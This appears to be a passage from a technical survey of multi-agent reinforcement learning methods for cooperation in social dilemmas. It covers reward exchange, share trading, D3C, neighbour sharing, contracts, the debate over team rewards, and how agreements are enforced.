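The swap is complete only if the partner's average has already fallen to −1. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, one defection lowers the partner's average from 2 to 1.7. A lone defector always receives its partner's average, so it gets 1.7, only slightly less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The penalty grows if it keeps defecting.

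Altmann and colleagues prove that under DRIVE, cooperation stays the better choice when every agent's rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or have the same constant added to them. Doubling all rewards, for example, also doubles the differences between them. The proof doesn't cover a change to one agent's rewards alone, because DRIVE, like a team reward, needs rewards in common units.

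### How DRIVE compared with earlier methods

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and a commons game with 12 agents. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE produced the most cooperation in both versions of Coins and in the commons game. DRIVE was slightly ahead in four-agent Coins, and MATE was slightly ahead in the commons game.

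They then changed the rewards during training in four ways. Rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, rose in steps from 10 to 13 times, or swung up and down while fading. The first three changes hardly affected DRIVE. Under the fourth, cooperation dropped whenever rewards neared zero and there was briefly no dilemma to solve, then recovered.

LIO stayed cooperative in four-player Coins but became much less cooperative in the other games. The limit on how much reward an agent can give another probably explains part of this. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where rewards grow steadily, the temptation to defect exceeds LIO's maximum of 3 halfway through training, and in the stepwise version it is at least 10 from the start.

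MATE withstood only the steady growth of rewards in the commons game. The inequality for x explains why it fails when rewards grow, but not why it also fails when they shrink, since the token is then larger than it needs to be. Perhaps oversized tokens obscure the rewards that the agents are supposed to learn from.

DRIVE also depends on agents following the protocol. A defector that sends no message incurs no penalty. In the donation game it would keep its payoff of 3, whereas cooperating would give it 2, so an agent that could stay silent would face the original dilemma again. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange. But an agent earning more than its neighbours has nothing to gain from their replies. A neighbour could also send a false reply, understating its average to make a penalty larger.

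The agents in these experiments had no such choice, because the training program carried out the exchange for them. In that respect DRIVE is closer to a reward rule that a designer imposes than to gifting, where each agent decides whether to give.

### Where the payments come from

When two agents use DRIVE, their total reward stays the same, because whatever one loses the other gains. With more agents, the total can change. Suppose one agent gets 3 by exploiting two co-players, which each get −1 and have averaged −1. The exploiter loses 4 only once, but each co-player gains 4, so the total rises from 1 to 5. If two agents each get 3 by exploiting a single co-player, both lose 4 but the co-player gains 4 only once, so the total falls from 5 to 1.

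The other methods differ in the same way:

| Method | What the giver's policy loses | Total training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum gifts | The gift | Unchanged |
| Gifts from a budget | Nothing | Rises by the amount given |
| LIO | Nothing | Rises by the amount paid |
| MATE, two players that both cooperate | Nothing | Rises by 4x |
| DRIVE, two players | The difference in reward | Unchanged |
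| DRIVE, three or more players | The largest difference | Can rise or fall |

LIO penalizes an agent for the rewards it gives to others, but only when training its incentive function. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy shouldn't be penalized for something it doesn't control. The policy therefore isn't trained to avoid situations in which the agent's own incentive function gives large rewards. The penalty is also multiplied by α = 0.0001, so giving a reward worth two apples in Clean Up counts as a loss of only 0.0002 of an apple. An apple-picking agent that had to give these rewards from its own harvest might well have offered less.

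A designer who trains all the agents can freely create reward for them to give one another, as long as the final comparison uses the collective return, which excludes these gifts. Even then, Lupu and Precup warn that a large enough gifting budget could make agents pursue gifts instead of apples. When agents have different owners, someone has to supply the reward they give. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) notes that LIO does not deduct gifts from the giver's own reward, and instead has agents redistribute the reward they already have. Gifts of objects need no outside supply, since an agent that hands over a key no longer has it. But *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that research on gifting has treated gifts only as numbers added to a reward.

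Rewarding cooperation is harder in larger groups because providing the rewards is itself a public good. In the linear public goods game with 20 players and a multiplier of 2, a player who contributes one unit loses 0.9 and gives 0.1 to each of the others. Nine co-players would have to give up their entire gain to cover that loss, and each does better if others provide the reward instead. The LIO experiments largely avoid this problem. In Clean Up, the only co-player receives the whole benefit of the cleaning. In Escape Room, one agent that receives 10 for leaving could give three others more than the 1 that each loses and still have a large net gain.

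## Stakes and contracts agreed between agents

An agent that decides at every step whether to pay its co-players can stop paying at any time. Agents can prevent this by committing in advance, either by giving one another a lasting share of their rewards or by signing a contract that fixes the payments for the whole game.

### Shares that neither side can take back alone

In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023), two agents can trade stakes in each other's rewards during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each agent starts with 100% of its own reward. A trade happens only if both agents request it in the same step, and they always swap equal percentages, with nothing else exchanged. Once each owns half of both rewards,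 a lone defection gives both agents −1.5, and cooperating becomes the dominant strategy.

Kölle and colleagues compared several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Total reward per round after training |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Equal split, imposed | −2 |
| Equal split in any step where both agents choose it | −4 |
| Trade in blocks of 50% | −2 |
| Trade in blocks of 10% | −2 |

The third arrangement failed because an agent could defect and refuse to split in the same step. In the share market, a stake lasts until both agents agree to trade it back, so an agent can't defect and keep the proceeds. The agents took a long time to learn to trade, though, and when they traded shares in blocks of 50%, they drifted toward mutual defection before recovering.

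With blocks of 10%, the agents seemed to need about 40% of their own reward and 60% of the other's to keep cooperating. In theory they need to share much less, because defecting here gives an agent 1 and takes 2 from its partner, so cooperating is better once each agent owns less than two thirds of its own reward. The agents had little reason to stop swapping at that point, since two agents that earn the same amount lose nothing by exchanging equal shares.

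The fixed price is more of a problem when agents earn different amounts. An agent that only cleans in Clean Up has no individual reward, so a picker that trades with it gives up part of its harvest and receives no reward in return. The picker may still gain from the cleaning, but the price doesn't depend on how much the cleaning is worth. In a small two-agent Clean Up, Kölle and colleagues let each agent name the share of its own reward it wanted to keep at the start of an episode, then applied the higher share to both. One agent learned to clean, and the joint reward rose from almost nothing to about 11, although the researchers couldn't tell whether it would stay there. With three agents, one also learned to clean when they could hold shares, and none did otherwise. Kölle and colleagues suggest that a broker could set prices and match offers.

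### Learning whom to share a loss with

D3C (decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise) lets each agent adjust its sharing by trial and error, without a trading partner's consent. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, write the method for losses, which agents try to keep low. Agent i has a row of weights Aᵢ₁, …, Aᵢₙ that are never negative and add up to 1. Weight Aᵢⱼ is the fraction of agent i's loss fᵢ that agent j bears. After sharing, agent i has the loss:

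fᵢᴬ = A₁ᵢf₁ + A₂ᵢf₂ + … + Aₙᵢfₙ

The total loss doesn't change. Reward exchange is a special case of this rule.

An agent can benefit from passing part of its loss to a co-player, because the co-player then has a reason to reduce that loss. For example, if the co-player's greed is causing the loss, the co-player now bears some of the damage.

The agents choose their weights to lower the price of anarchy, the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. It is 1 when even the worst equilibrium is as good as possible. The full objective is:

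minimise ρ(fᴬ) − ν Σᵢ log Aᵢᵢ

Here ρ is the price of anarchy, and the second term penalises agents for giving away their own losses. Calculating ρ would require finding every equilibrium, so Gemp and colleagues consider only the short line from the agents' current strategies to the ones they would have after their next update. If losses are positive and change smoothly, and the update has a small enough size Δt, the price of anarchy on this line is approximately no more than the largest of these values across the agents:

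ρᵢ = 1 + Δt · max(0, d(log fᵢᴬ)/dt + ‖∇ᵢfᵢᴬ‖² / (μ̄fᵢᴬ))

The first term inside the brackets is the rate at which agent i's shared loss is growing, relative to its size. The second depends on how strongly the agent's own strategy affects that loss, and μ̄ is a constant that the designer sets. Each agent can therefore work on its own ρᵢ. In practice it updates its row Aᵢ with:

Aᵢ ← Aᵢ − η∇[max(0, dfᵢᴬ/dt + ε) − ν log Aᵢᵢ]

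The gradient is with respect to Aᵢ, η is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant that replaces the second term. Apart from the penalty's effect, an agent changes its weights only when its loss is not falling fast enough.

The update drops the logarithm so that losses can be negative. This also removes an oddity in the price of anarchy, where adding the same constant to every loss changes the ratio but not the incentives. If selfish drivers need 80 minutes and the best plan takes 65, the ratio is 1.23. If every trip took 100 minutes longer, the ratio would fall to 1.09.

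Reinforcement learners usually can't calculate this gradient, so they estimate it. An agent changes its row slightly at random, keeps the new row for a random number of training steps, and compares its average return with the one from its previous trial. If the return has fallen, it moves the row in the opposite direction. The agents only have to tell one another their rewards.

### How well D3C worked

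Gemp and colleagues first tested the method with exact gradients. In a traffic game, four drivers choose between two routes, and each takes 65 minutes when they split evenly. Trips would take this long if each route had one road that takes 10 minutes per car on it and another that always takes 45. Adding a shortcut makes trips longer, because each driver saves time by taking it whatever the others do, and when all four take it, each trip lasts 80 minutes. Selfish learners ended up with these 80-minute trips, a price of anarchy of 80/65, while D3C agents came close to the best total travel time on average. D3C agents also had shorter trips than selfish learners across 1,000 randomly generated networks of this kind.

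In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish learners reach a total loss 10/9 times the minimum, while D3C agents reached the minimum in 1,000 runs. Selfishness raised the total loss by only 11% in this game and 23% in the traffic game, so neither is a very severe dilemma.

Three tests used reinforcement learning:

- In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two agents around a table, and one can escape only if the other moves out of its way. D3C agents approached the highest possible total return.
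- In Coins, they approached the return of agents trained on the total reward. But in some runs they went back to taking each other's coins for a while before they cooperated again.
- In Clean Up with five agents, both the total and individual returns were higher than for selfish agents. Agents trained on the total always split into three pickers and two full-time cleaners, whereas D3C agents took turns, so all of them ate some apples.

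Gemp and colleagues wanted sharing to be attractive to self-interested agents, so they added a penalty to the objective for moving away from one's own loss. But they set the penalty's weight, ν, to 0 in every game except Coins, where it was 0.00001. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that are reluctant to share.

A recent test suggests that D3C doesn't always scale well. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, in which agents learn when to fine defectors. D3C did well in Coins and in a four-agent game about clearing snow, though it learned more slowly than their method. In a four-agent Stag Hunt, an agent that hunted early left the map and missed the rewards from later hunts. D3C agents therefore tended to wait until the last few steps, when they could miss their chance to hunt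 together.

In Foraging, a game with 12 agents, D3C did worse than independent learners. Most agents eat berries worth 3, but a few can also take forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently lowers the value of the other berries to 1. Tang and colleagues don't explain why D3C did worse. Noise is a likely cause, because each agent has to tune 12 weights from a single comparison of returns while the other 11 agents are changing theirs. The experiment also gave every baseline an extra punishment action, which may have made learning harder.

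### Sharing only with neighbours

An agent whose actions mainly affect its neighbours doesn't need to share its reward with everyone. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a method called LToS. Each agent has two policies. At every step, the high-level policy divides the agent's reward between the agent and its neighbours. The low-level policy then chooses the agent's action in the game, given the fraction of each neighbour's reward that the agent will receive.

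In theory, the low-level policy maximises the agent's reward after sharing, while the high-level policy maximises the group's total reward. Sharing doesn't change that total, so the high-level policy can increase it only by changing how agents act. However, Yi and colleagues trained both policies on the agent's own reward after sharing, which only approximates the group's goal.

They tested LToS in a game called Jungle, where 20 agents look for 12 pieces of food. Eating earns 1, but attacking another agent earns 2 and costs the victim 4. Each agent shares with the three agents closest to it, and these change as the agents move. In a second task, each agent controls the traffic lights at one intersection. The table compares LToS with the same low-level learner without sharing and with fixed fractions, averaged over five runs:

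| Sharing | Jungle: reward per step (higher is better) | 36 intersections in a grid: red lights per vehicle at each (lower is better) | 33 intersections in Shenzhen: the same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Fixed fractions | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| Learned fractions | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Estimated limit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Fixed sharing helped little or not at all, so most of the gain came from adapting the fractions to the situation. In the grid, most agents kept less of their reward during the two rush hours, and least during the heavier one.

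The method also scaled well. When Yi and colleagues raised the number of agents in Jungle from 10 to 50, and the amount of food in proportion, the reward per step rose from 0.71 to 0.91. The map stayed the same size, so food was also easier to reach, but LToS did better than the versions without learned sharing at every group size. An agent with three neighbours sets four fractions no matter how large the group is. However, sharing with neighbours does little for effects at a distance. In Clean Up, the agents that benefit from a clean river are in the orchard, so a cleaner may have nobody nearby with a harvest to share.

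### Contracts that set payments for the whole game

With a contract, payments can depend on what agents do as well as on what they earn. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add a short negotiation before play. One agent proposes a contract, which specifies a transfer for every state and every combination of actions, and possibly a payment on signing. The transfers add up to zero. If every agent accepts, the contract applies for the whole game. If any agent refuses, all of them play the original game. Agents that sign may still take any action, but they can't avoid the payments.

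In the donation game, a contract might require any defector to pay the other player 1.5. A lone defector then gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A lone cooperator gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, more than the 0 it would get by defecting too. Cooperating is therefore dominant, and both players prefer signing, which gives each of them 2, to refusing, which gives each of them 0.

Contracts can also remove a bad equilibrium that reward sharing leaves in place, such as "nobody cleans" in the three-agent cleaning game. Suppose a contract fines every idle agent 1.1 and divides the money between the other two. Without the contract, cleaning never lowers an agent's payoff by more than 1, so the fine makes cleaning the dominant strategy. This works because the contract's payments depend on who cleaned, whereas shared reward depends only on what the agents earned.

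The main theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues says that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts achieves the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats. The theorem assumes that:

- every agent observes the full state, and the contract can depend on the state and on every agent's action;
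- the proposer can choose any balanced set of transfers up to Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), where Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward possible in one step (with γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the largest reward);
- only one agent can make a proposal.

If the next state always reveals which agent, if any, departed from the best plan, the contract only needs to depend on the current and next states.

The proof starts from the proposer's interests. No co-player will accept less than it would get without a contract, so the most the proposer can obtain is:

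highest possible total − what the co-players would get without a contract

To get this much, the proposer must maximize the total, so it offers a contract that punishes every departure from the best plan. It then sets the signing payment so that each co-player is no better off than before. In the donation game, player 1 could ask player 2 to pay 2 for signing. Both would then cooperate, leaving player 1 with 4 and player 2 with 0.

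Player 2 is indifferent to this offer, but refusing it can't be part of an equilibrium. If player 2 refused, player 1 could offer slightly more, but it would always do better by making the increase smaller, so it would have no best offer.

The result can fail with two or more proposers because an agent might propose a contract mainly to improve its own position if it later refuses another agent's proposal. Christoffersen and colleagues note that letting every agent propose would be fairer but isn't compatible with their guarantee. A designer could also limit the size of transfers, but this might lower the total reward.

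### What agents learned to sign

The theorem doesn't establish whether agents can learn to find such contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues tested this with groups of two, four and eight PPO agents, using five runs for each setting. They wrote the terms of the contracts themselves and left agents to negotiate only one number. In Clean Up, this number set a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, it set a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple with few other apples nearby.

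In another game, an ambulance loses 100 for every step it spends on the road, while the cars in front of it lose only 1. The best outcome requires the cars to hold back, which makes them worse off unless the ambulance compensates them.

Agents that learned to play and to choose contracts at the same time had trouble in larger groups in Harvest and Clean Up, probably because they settled on a contract before they knew how to play under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two phases. Agents first play under randomly chosen contracts and learn what each is worth to them. They then stop updating how they play and learn which contracts to propose and accept.

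This method, called MOCA, did better than selfish training in every game except two-agent Harvest, where the agents rarely interfered with each other. With the same exception, it at least matched a single learner that controlled all the agents in Harvest, Clean Up and the ambulance game. That learner is not a reliable upper limit, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In a simple public goods game, both the joint learner and one-phase training did better than MOCA, especially in larger groups.

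The experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to agree on how much reward to transfer for a behaviour once someone has identified it as worth rewarding. They don't test whether agents could identify such behaviour themselves. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that people designed the contracts, and suggest learning which aspects of the state a contract should mention.

### Information, enforcement and the division of the gains

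The four arrangements make different demands on agents and divide the gains differently:

| | Share trading | D3C | LToS | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What others must observe** | Rewards | Rewards | Neighbours' rewards and fractions | States, and usually everyone's actions |
| **Who can change the terms** | Both trading partners together | Each agent, for its own reward | Each agent, for its own reward | Nobody after signing |
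| **How it grows with n agents** | Up to n² holdings | n weights per agent | Depends on the number of neighbours | Exponentially, if terms cover every joint action |
| **Who gets the gain** | Shareholders | Whoever the learned weights favour | Whoever the learned fractions favour | The proposer, in theory |

In all four cases, the training program enforced the payments. If the agents had different owners, checking earnings might be easier than checking every action, which would favour shares over contracts. Willis and colleagues make a related argument for fixed reward exchange, that it needs only one commitment in advance, while payments for particular actions can require terms for every joint action in every state. They also point out that share trading and D3C don't show the smallest transfer that would be enough.

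Gemp and colleagues cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that no mechanism can always combine the best total outcome, balanced payments, voluntary participation and equilibrium behaviour. D3C guarantees only balanced payments and aims to approximate the rest. Contracts appear to achieve all four, but the contract theorem assumes that agents have no private information, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders privately know what a good is worth to them. If a proposer didn't know what its co-players would earn without a contract, it might ask for too much and be refused, even when a deal would have benefited everyone.

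## Whether a shared reward solves the dilemma or removes it

A designer can impose a team reward without the consent of the agents or their owners, which trading shares and signing contracts require. Researchers disagree about what the resulting cooperation achieves. Some hold that the designer has replaced the social dilemma with an easier game, so we learn nothing about agents whose owners want different things. Others treat the rewards as the designer's to choose. In their view, if one party owns all the agents, the conflict came from how that party assigned the rewards, and assigning them differently solves it.

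### The objection that the game has changed

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes games in which all agents share a goal as a particularly easy case that sidesteps much harder problems of cooperation. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) name trust, deception and commitment as problems that arise when motives are mixed. An agent on a team reward has no reason to deceive a co-player or break a promise to it, so its co-players get no practice at spotting deception or making promises that others can rely on.

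Dafoe and colleagues want research on cooperation to take the agents' fundamental preferences as given. Researchers may improve how agents understand one another, communicate and make commitments, or improve the institutions around them. A team reward instead changes what the agents want. Dafoe and colleagues consider "horizontal" problems central to the field. These involve several principals (the people or organisations that agents act for) whose preferences all count.

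Willis and colleagues argue that it may not be rational to adopt a prosocial reward that a designer adds to an agent's own, which makes such rewards unsuitable for independent, self-interested agents. Suppose, for example, that two owners in the donation game each decide whether to train their agent on its own reward or on the team reward. An agent trained on the team reward cooperates, and one trained on its own reward defects. The owners therefore face the payoffs of the original game and the same dilemma their agents had, because each does better with individual reward whatever the other chooses.

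### The reply that the designer created the conflict

An example from Du and colleagues supports the opposite view. Footballers who only want their team to win will pass the ball whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If the club also pays each player for the goals they score, some will shoot when they should pass. If the opposing manager offers a much larger sum for the first own goal, the players face a social dilemma. A club that stops paying for goals is correcting its own mistake rather than avoiding a hard problem of cooperation.

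Researchers who work on cooperative tasks mostly assume this view without arguing for it. Tumer and Wolpert, for instance, assume in their work on difference rewards that a designer may give each agent whatever reward best serves the team. OpenAI Five's shared reward likewise removed a conflict over gold that the game itself didn't contain.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between one principal and its agent "vertical" and note that a person and a machine that pursues the person's goals have purely common interests. The same holds for one owner with seven cleaning robots. Dafoe and colleagues would probably accept a team reward for the robots, but they wouldn't count it as progress on horizontal problems.

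Ownership doesn't settle every case, though. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) consider a city of self-driving cars. They deny that a single shared objective is a solution, because they assume that passengers want to shorten their own commute, not the city's average. Even if one company owned every car, the passengers' interests would still differ.

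Kwon and colleagues ran one of their tests on the traffic game that Gemp and colleagues had used for D3C, with four drivers and a shortcut, but in their version the city wants low emissions. Trees offset the emissions of one car on each of the two ordinary routes and two cars on the shortcut, so the cleanest plan is to split the cars that way. With the road times in their example, the passengers on the ordinary routes then travel for 75 minutes and those on the shortcut for 60. If the cars split evenly between the ordinary routes, everyone would travel for 65. Kwon and colleagues found that their agents, which learned how to share their losses, cut emissions at the expense of travel time. A team reward could also make the cars follow the cleanest plan, but the passengers on the ordinary routes would still have reason to complain about their longer trips.

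It matters whether an agent's individual reward measures something that a person or organisation cares about. A hero's gold in Dota 2 does not, but a passenger's travel time does, so a designer who replaces each passenger's time with the group average overrides some passengers' interests.

Laws and institutions change games all the time, so changing a game isn't wrong in itself. Kwon and colleagues mention a plan to close the Strand, a road in London, to motorists, which the local council expected to improve traffic flow. In the four-car example, closing the shortcut cuts selfish drivers' travel time from 80 minutes to 65 without changing what they want.

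### What happens when a defector joins

An agent that has learned to cooperate under a team reward may later meet agents that don't share their rewards. The Schelling diagrams of Guo and colleagues give some idea of what happens then, because they show rewards, averaged over 30 episodes, for groups that mix agents trained on a team reward with agents trained on individual reward.

On the Open map of Commons Harvest, a single defector severely reduces the other agents' returns by eating the last apple in a patch. The cooperators have learned to leave plenty of apples on the map, so they tend to hold back even more when a defector is around. On the Closed map, the other agents' returns hold up against one defector, because an agent that has stripped one room must find the entrance to the other before it can do more damage. On both maps, the lone defector earns less than it would have by cooperating.

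In Clean Up, where the diagram shows greed, a lone defector profits from the others' cleaning. In Coop Mining, a defector gains because cooperators concentrate on gold and leave the iron for the defector.

Guo and colleagues also match five of their games to classic two-player dilemmas, but the diagrams mostly disagree with the labels:

| Game | Classic dilemma assigned to it | Incentive to defect in the diagram |
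|---|---|---|
| Coins | Prisoner's Dilemma (greed and fear) | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Prisoner's Dilemma (greed and fear) | Mainly greed |
| Mushrooms | Chicken (greed) | Fear |
| Coop Mining | Stag Hunt (fear) | Mainly greed |
| Gift Refinement | Stag Hunt (fear) | Fear |

The result for Coins is hard to reconcile with the game's rules. When paired with a partner that takes only its own colour, a selfish player can take coins of both colours and never incurs the penalty of 2, so it should earn more than a cooperator would.

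One likely reason for such mismatches is that the defectors had trained only with other selfish agents, so they hadn't learned how to exploit cooperators. On the Open map, a more effective defector would take most of the apples that the cooperators leave but spare the last few in each patch. The diagrams may therefore understate how much an agent can gain by defecting. A stricter test would freeze six trained cooperators and train a seventh agent alongside them on its individual reward.

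Agents trained on a team reward also have little reason to defend themselves. Du and colleagues say that an agent that meets strangers must cooperate with like-minded partners while resisting exploitation by others, and that it needs to encounter sufficiently diverse behaviour in training to learn this. But diverse partners may not be enough if the agent still learns from the team's reward. In the donation game, an agent that learns from the mean reward keeps cooperating even with a constant defector, although each act of cooperation lowers its own payoff by 1. It would learn to retaliate only if retaliation made a defector cooperate soon enough for the agent to notice.

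### Tests with unfamiliar partners

The Melting Pot suite tests trained agents with co-players they have never encountered. Kwon and colleagues ran tests of this kind in Clean Up, using trained bots with fixed behaviors as the unfamiliar partners. Some bots were altruistic, some were free riders, some took turns cleaning, and some reciprocated.

They compared agents trained on the team's total reward with agents that used a version of D3C. One D3C group learned to share in a way that raised the total reward minus a penalty for inequality:

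Σᵢ (rᵢ − |rᵢ − r̄|)

where r̄ is the mean reward. Over three training runs, this group earned about as much in total as the team-reward agents and divided it far more equally. Two or three of the seven team-reward agents cleaned all the time while the others ate.

With unfamiliar partners, the agents with the inequality penalty had the highest average score. They beat even the agents trained directly in the test scenarios, which Kwon and colleagues had meant as an upper bound, so the directly trained agents had probably not finished learning. The team-reward agents scored lower than both groups.

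Kwon and colleagues suspect that turn-taking explains the result. An agent that has learned to clean full-time will keep cleaning and eat nothing, even among altruistic bots that already clean enough. An agent used to both jobs can pick apples instead. If so, the team-reward agents' weakness was their rigid division of labour, which would have hurt them even among cooperative strangers. The average score also combines scenarios with free riders and scenarios with altruists, so a high average doesn't by itself mean that an agent resists exploitation.

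### Sharing that agents can decline

Voluntary sharing lies between the two positions. The agents keep their own interests, but those that agree to share a reward then act to increase it. Whether this solves the dilemma depends on which agents agree to share.

In a linear public goods game with a multiplier of 2 and four players who start with one unit each, every unit contributed returns 0.5 to each player. Selfish players contribute nothing and earn 1 each. If all four share their rewards fully, they contribute everything and earn 2 each.

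Now suppose that only three of them share. A contribution costs the three 1 and returns 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to them, so they still contribute. Each earns 1.5, while the outsider keeps its unit, collects the same 1.5 and ends up with 2.5. Two players who share would gain nothing by contributing, because they would get back exactly what they put in:

| Players who share | Each of them earns | Each outsider earns | Total |
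|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 4 |
| Two, who keep their units | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two, who contribute | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Three | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Four | 2 | – | 8 |

If the other three players share their rewards, a player earns 2.5 by staying out and only 2 by joining. But if one of the three then leaves as well and the last two stop contributing, the one who left drops from 1.5 to 1. A group of three is therefore stable, but the players will disagree about who gets to stay out. The dilemma has moved to the decision to join, which resembles a game of Chicken.

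Larger groups do worse. With 20 players and the same multiplier, 11 have to share their rewards before they gain by contributing. They then earn 1.1 each, only 0.1 more than without the agreement, while the nine outsiders earn 2.1 each. A higher multiplier can also lower the total. If it rises to 2.2 in the four-player game, two members who share already gain by contributing. A member of a three-player agreement can then leave and earn 2.1 instead of 1.65, because the other two will keep contributing. The agreement shrinks to two members, and the total falls from 7 to 6.4, although the best possible total rises from 8 to 8.8.

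This changes if the agreement binds only when all four players sign. If anyone refuses, everybody earns 1, so a player whose three co-players have signed gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. If somebody else refuses, the player gets 1 either way. The contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues also take effect only if every player signs.

The condition deters refusal only if the other three players would actually walk away when one refuses. Once one player has refused, however, the others would each earn 1.5 by sharing among themselves and only 1 by walking away. A player who expects them to share will refuse and collect 2.5. The condition therefore works only if the players can also bind themselves not to make a smaller agreement afterwards, or if somebody else can forbid it.

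Even with two players, beliefs about what the other will do can prevent an agreement. In the version of Chicken that Willis and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and defecting against a cooperator gives 4. A player who expects the other to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign an agreement that would leave it with 3. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player has reason to expect the other to defect, so both can see that they need the agreement.

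### Whether different agents' rewards can be added

A team reward makes sense only if the individual rewards are in common units. When those rewards represent the interests of different people, the choice of units affects both what the agents should do and who benefits.

Willis and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they triple one player's rewards. Mutual cooperation then gives player 1 a reward of 9 and player 2 a reward of 3, and mutual defection gives them 3 and 1. To make cooperation worthwhile, each player can keep at most half of its own reward. But player 1 needs to pass only 1/18 of its reward to player 2, which leaves a surplus of 4 to assign. They discuss three ways to divide the total of 12:

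| Principle | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the whole surplus to player 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Aim for a ratio of two to one | 8 | 4 |
| Keep the original ratio of three to one | About 9 | About 3 |

Both players do better under all three than under mutual defection, so we can't tell which is fair from the fact that both gain. Equal rewards look fair if the two players' units are comparable. But if player 1's unit is worth only a third of player 2's, equal numbers give player 1 a third of what player 2 gets.

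Owners who report their own rewards could exploit this. In the donation game, quadrupling player 1's rewards makes player 1 defect under a team reward, while player 2 still cooperates. If player 1's true rewards are unchanged and its owner has merely reported them as four times larger, player 1 actually gets 3 and player 2 gets −1. Exaggerating works if the team reward is only a training signal, but if the players actually have to pay each other, an owner who exaggerates must also pay more.

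Kwon and colleagues point to a general limit on what a group can achieve when its members might misreport. Roberts' theorem (1979) shows that a mechanism that gives everyone a reason to be honest can reliably optimise only weighted sums of the members' individual objectives. That rules out some goals a designer might prefer, such as helping the worst-off agent as much as possible, and somebody must still choose the weights.

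A designer who discards individual rewards altogether can no longer steer the agents toward a different goal by reassigning shares, because when all agents have the same objective, any weighted average of their objectives is that same objective. Keeping a record of the individual rewards lets the designer change the weights later, for instance if the agents that clean turn out to get too little.

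### Who observes and enforces the sharing

Separate owners have no training program that sees every agent's reward and carries out the sharing for them.

Suppose all four players in the public goods game sign an agreement to share their rewards, but it covers only the rewards they report. One player secretly keeps its unit. The other three contribute, the pot returns 1.5 to everyone, and the cheat ends up with 2.5. The payoffs are the same as if the cheat had never signed, so a player's membership adds nothing if nobody can check its reports. The honest players can tell from the size of the pot that somebody withheld a unit, but if contributions are anonymous, they can't tell who. Holmstrom described this problem in teams of workers.

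Inspections deter cheating only if they are frequent or the penalties are large. Cheating gains a player 0.5, so the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty must exceed 0.5. If inspectors catch one cheater in ten, the penalty must be more than 5, but a cheater has only 2.5 to lose. Taking all 2.5 is a deterrent only if inspectors catch more than one cheater in five. Players could have more to lose if they paid a deposit in advance or valued their future dealings with each other.

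Willis and colleagues list several ways to enforce a commitment, and each depends on access to the right information. Reputation keeps agents honest if others hear about their conduct. A court can act once the injured party has noticed the breach and can prove it. A smart contract makes the payment without a third party, but it responds only to rewards that its code can read. Programs that inspect one another before they play need access to each other's code, which their owners may prefer to keep private.

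Willis and colleagues introduce reward transfer with the example of villagers who cut timber in a common forest and agree to give one another part of their wood. The villagers can check that everyone keeps this agreement because wood is easy to count and hard to hide. If they agreed to share their enjoyment of the forest instead, nobody could verify what anyone owed.

Enforcing an agreement can also affect people outside it. Willis and colleagues warn that mutual cooperation can harm those it excludes, as when firms collude, and Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of research on cooperation. Two competing shops face a social dilemma when each gains by undercutting the other but both would earn more if they kept prices high. If they pool their profits, neither has a reason to cut its price. The shared reward resolves the dilemma for the shops, but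 their customers pay higher prices. A court might well refuse to enforce this agreement, even if it would enforce the villagers' agreement.
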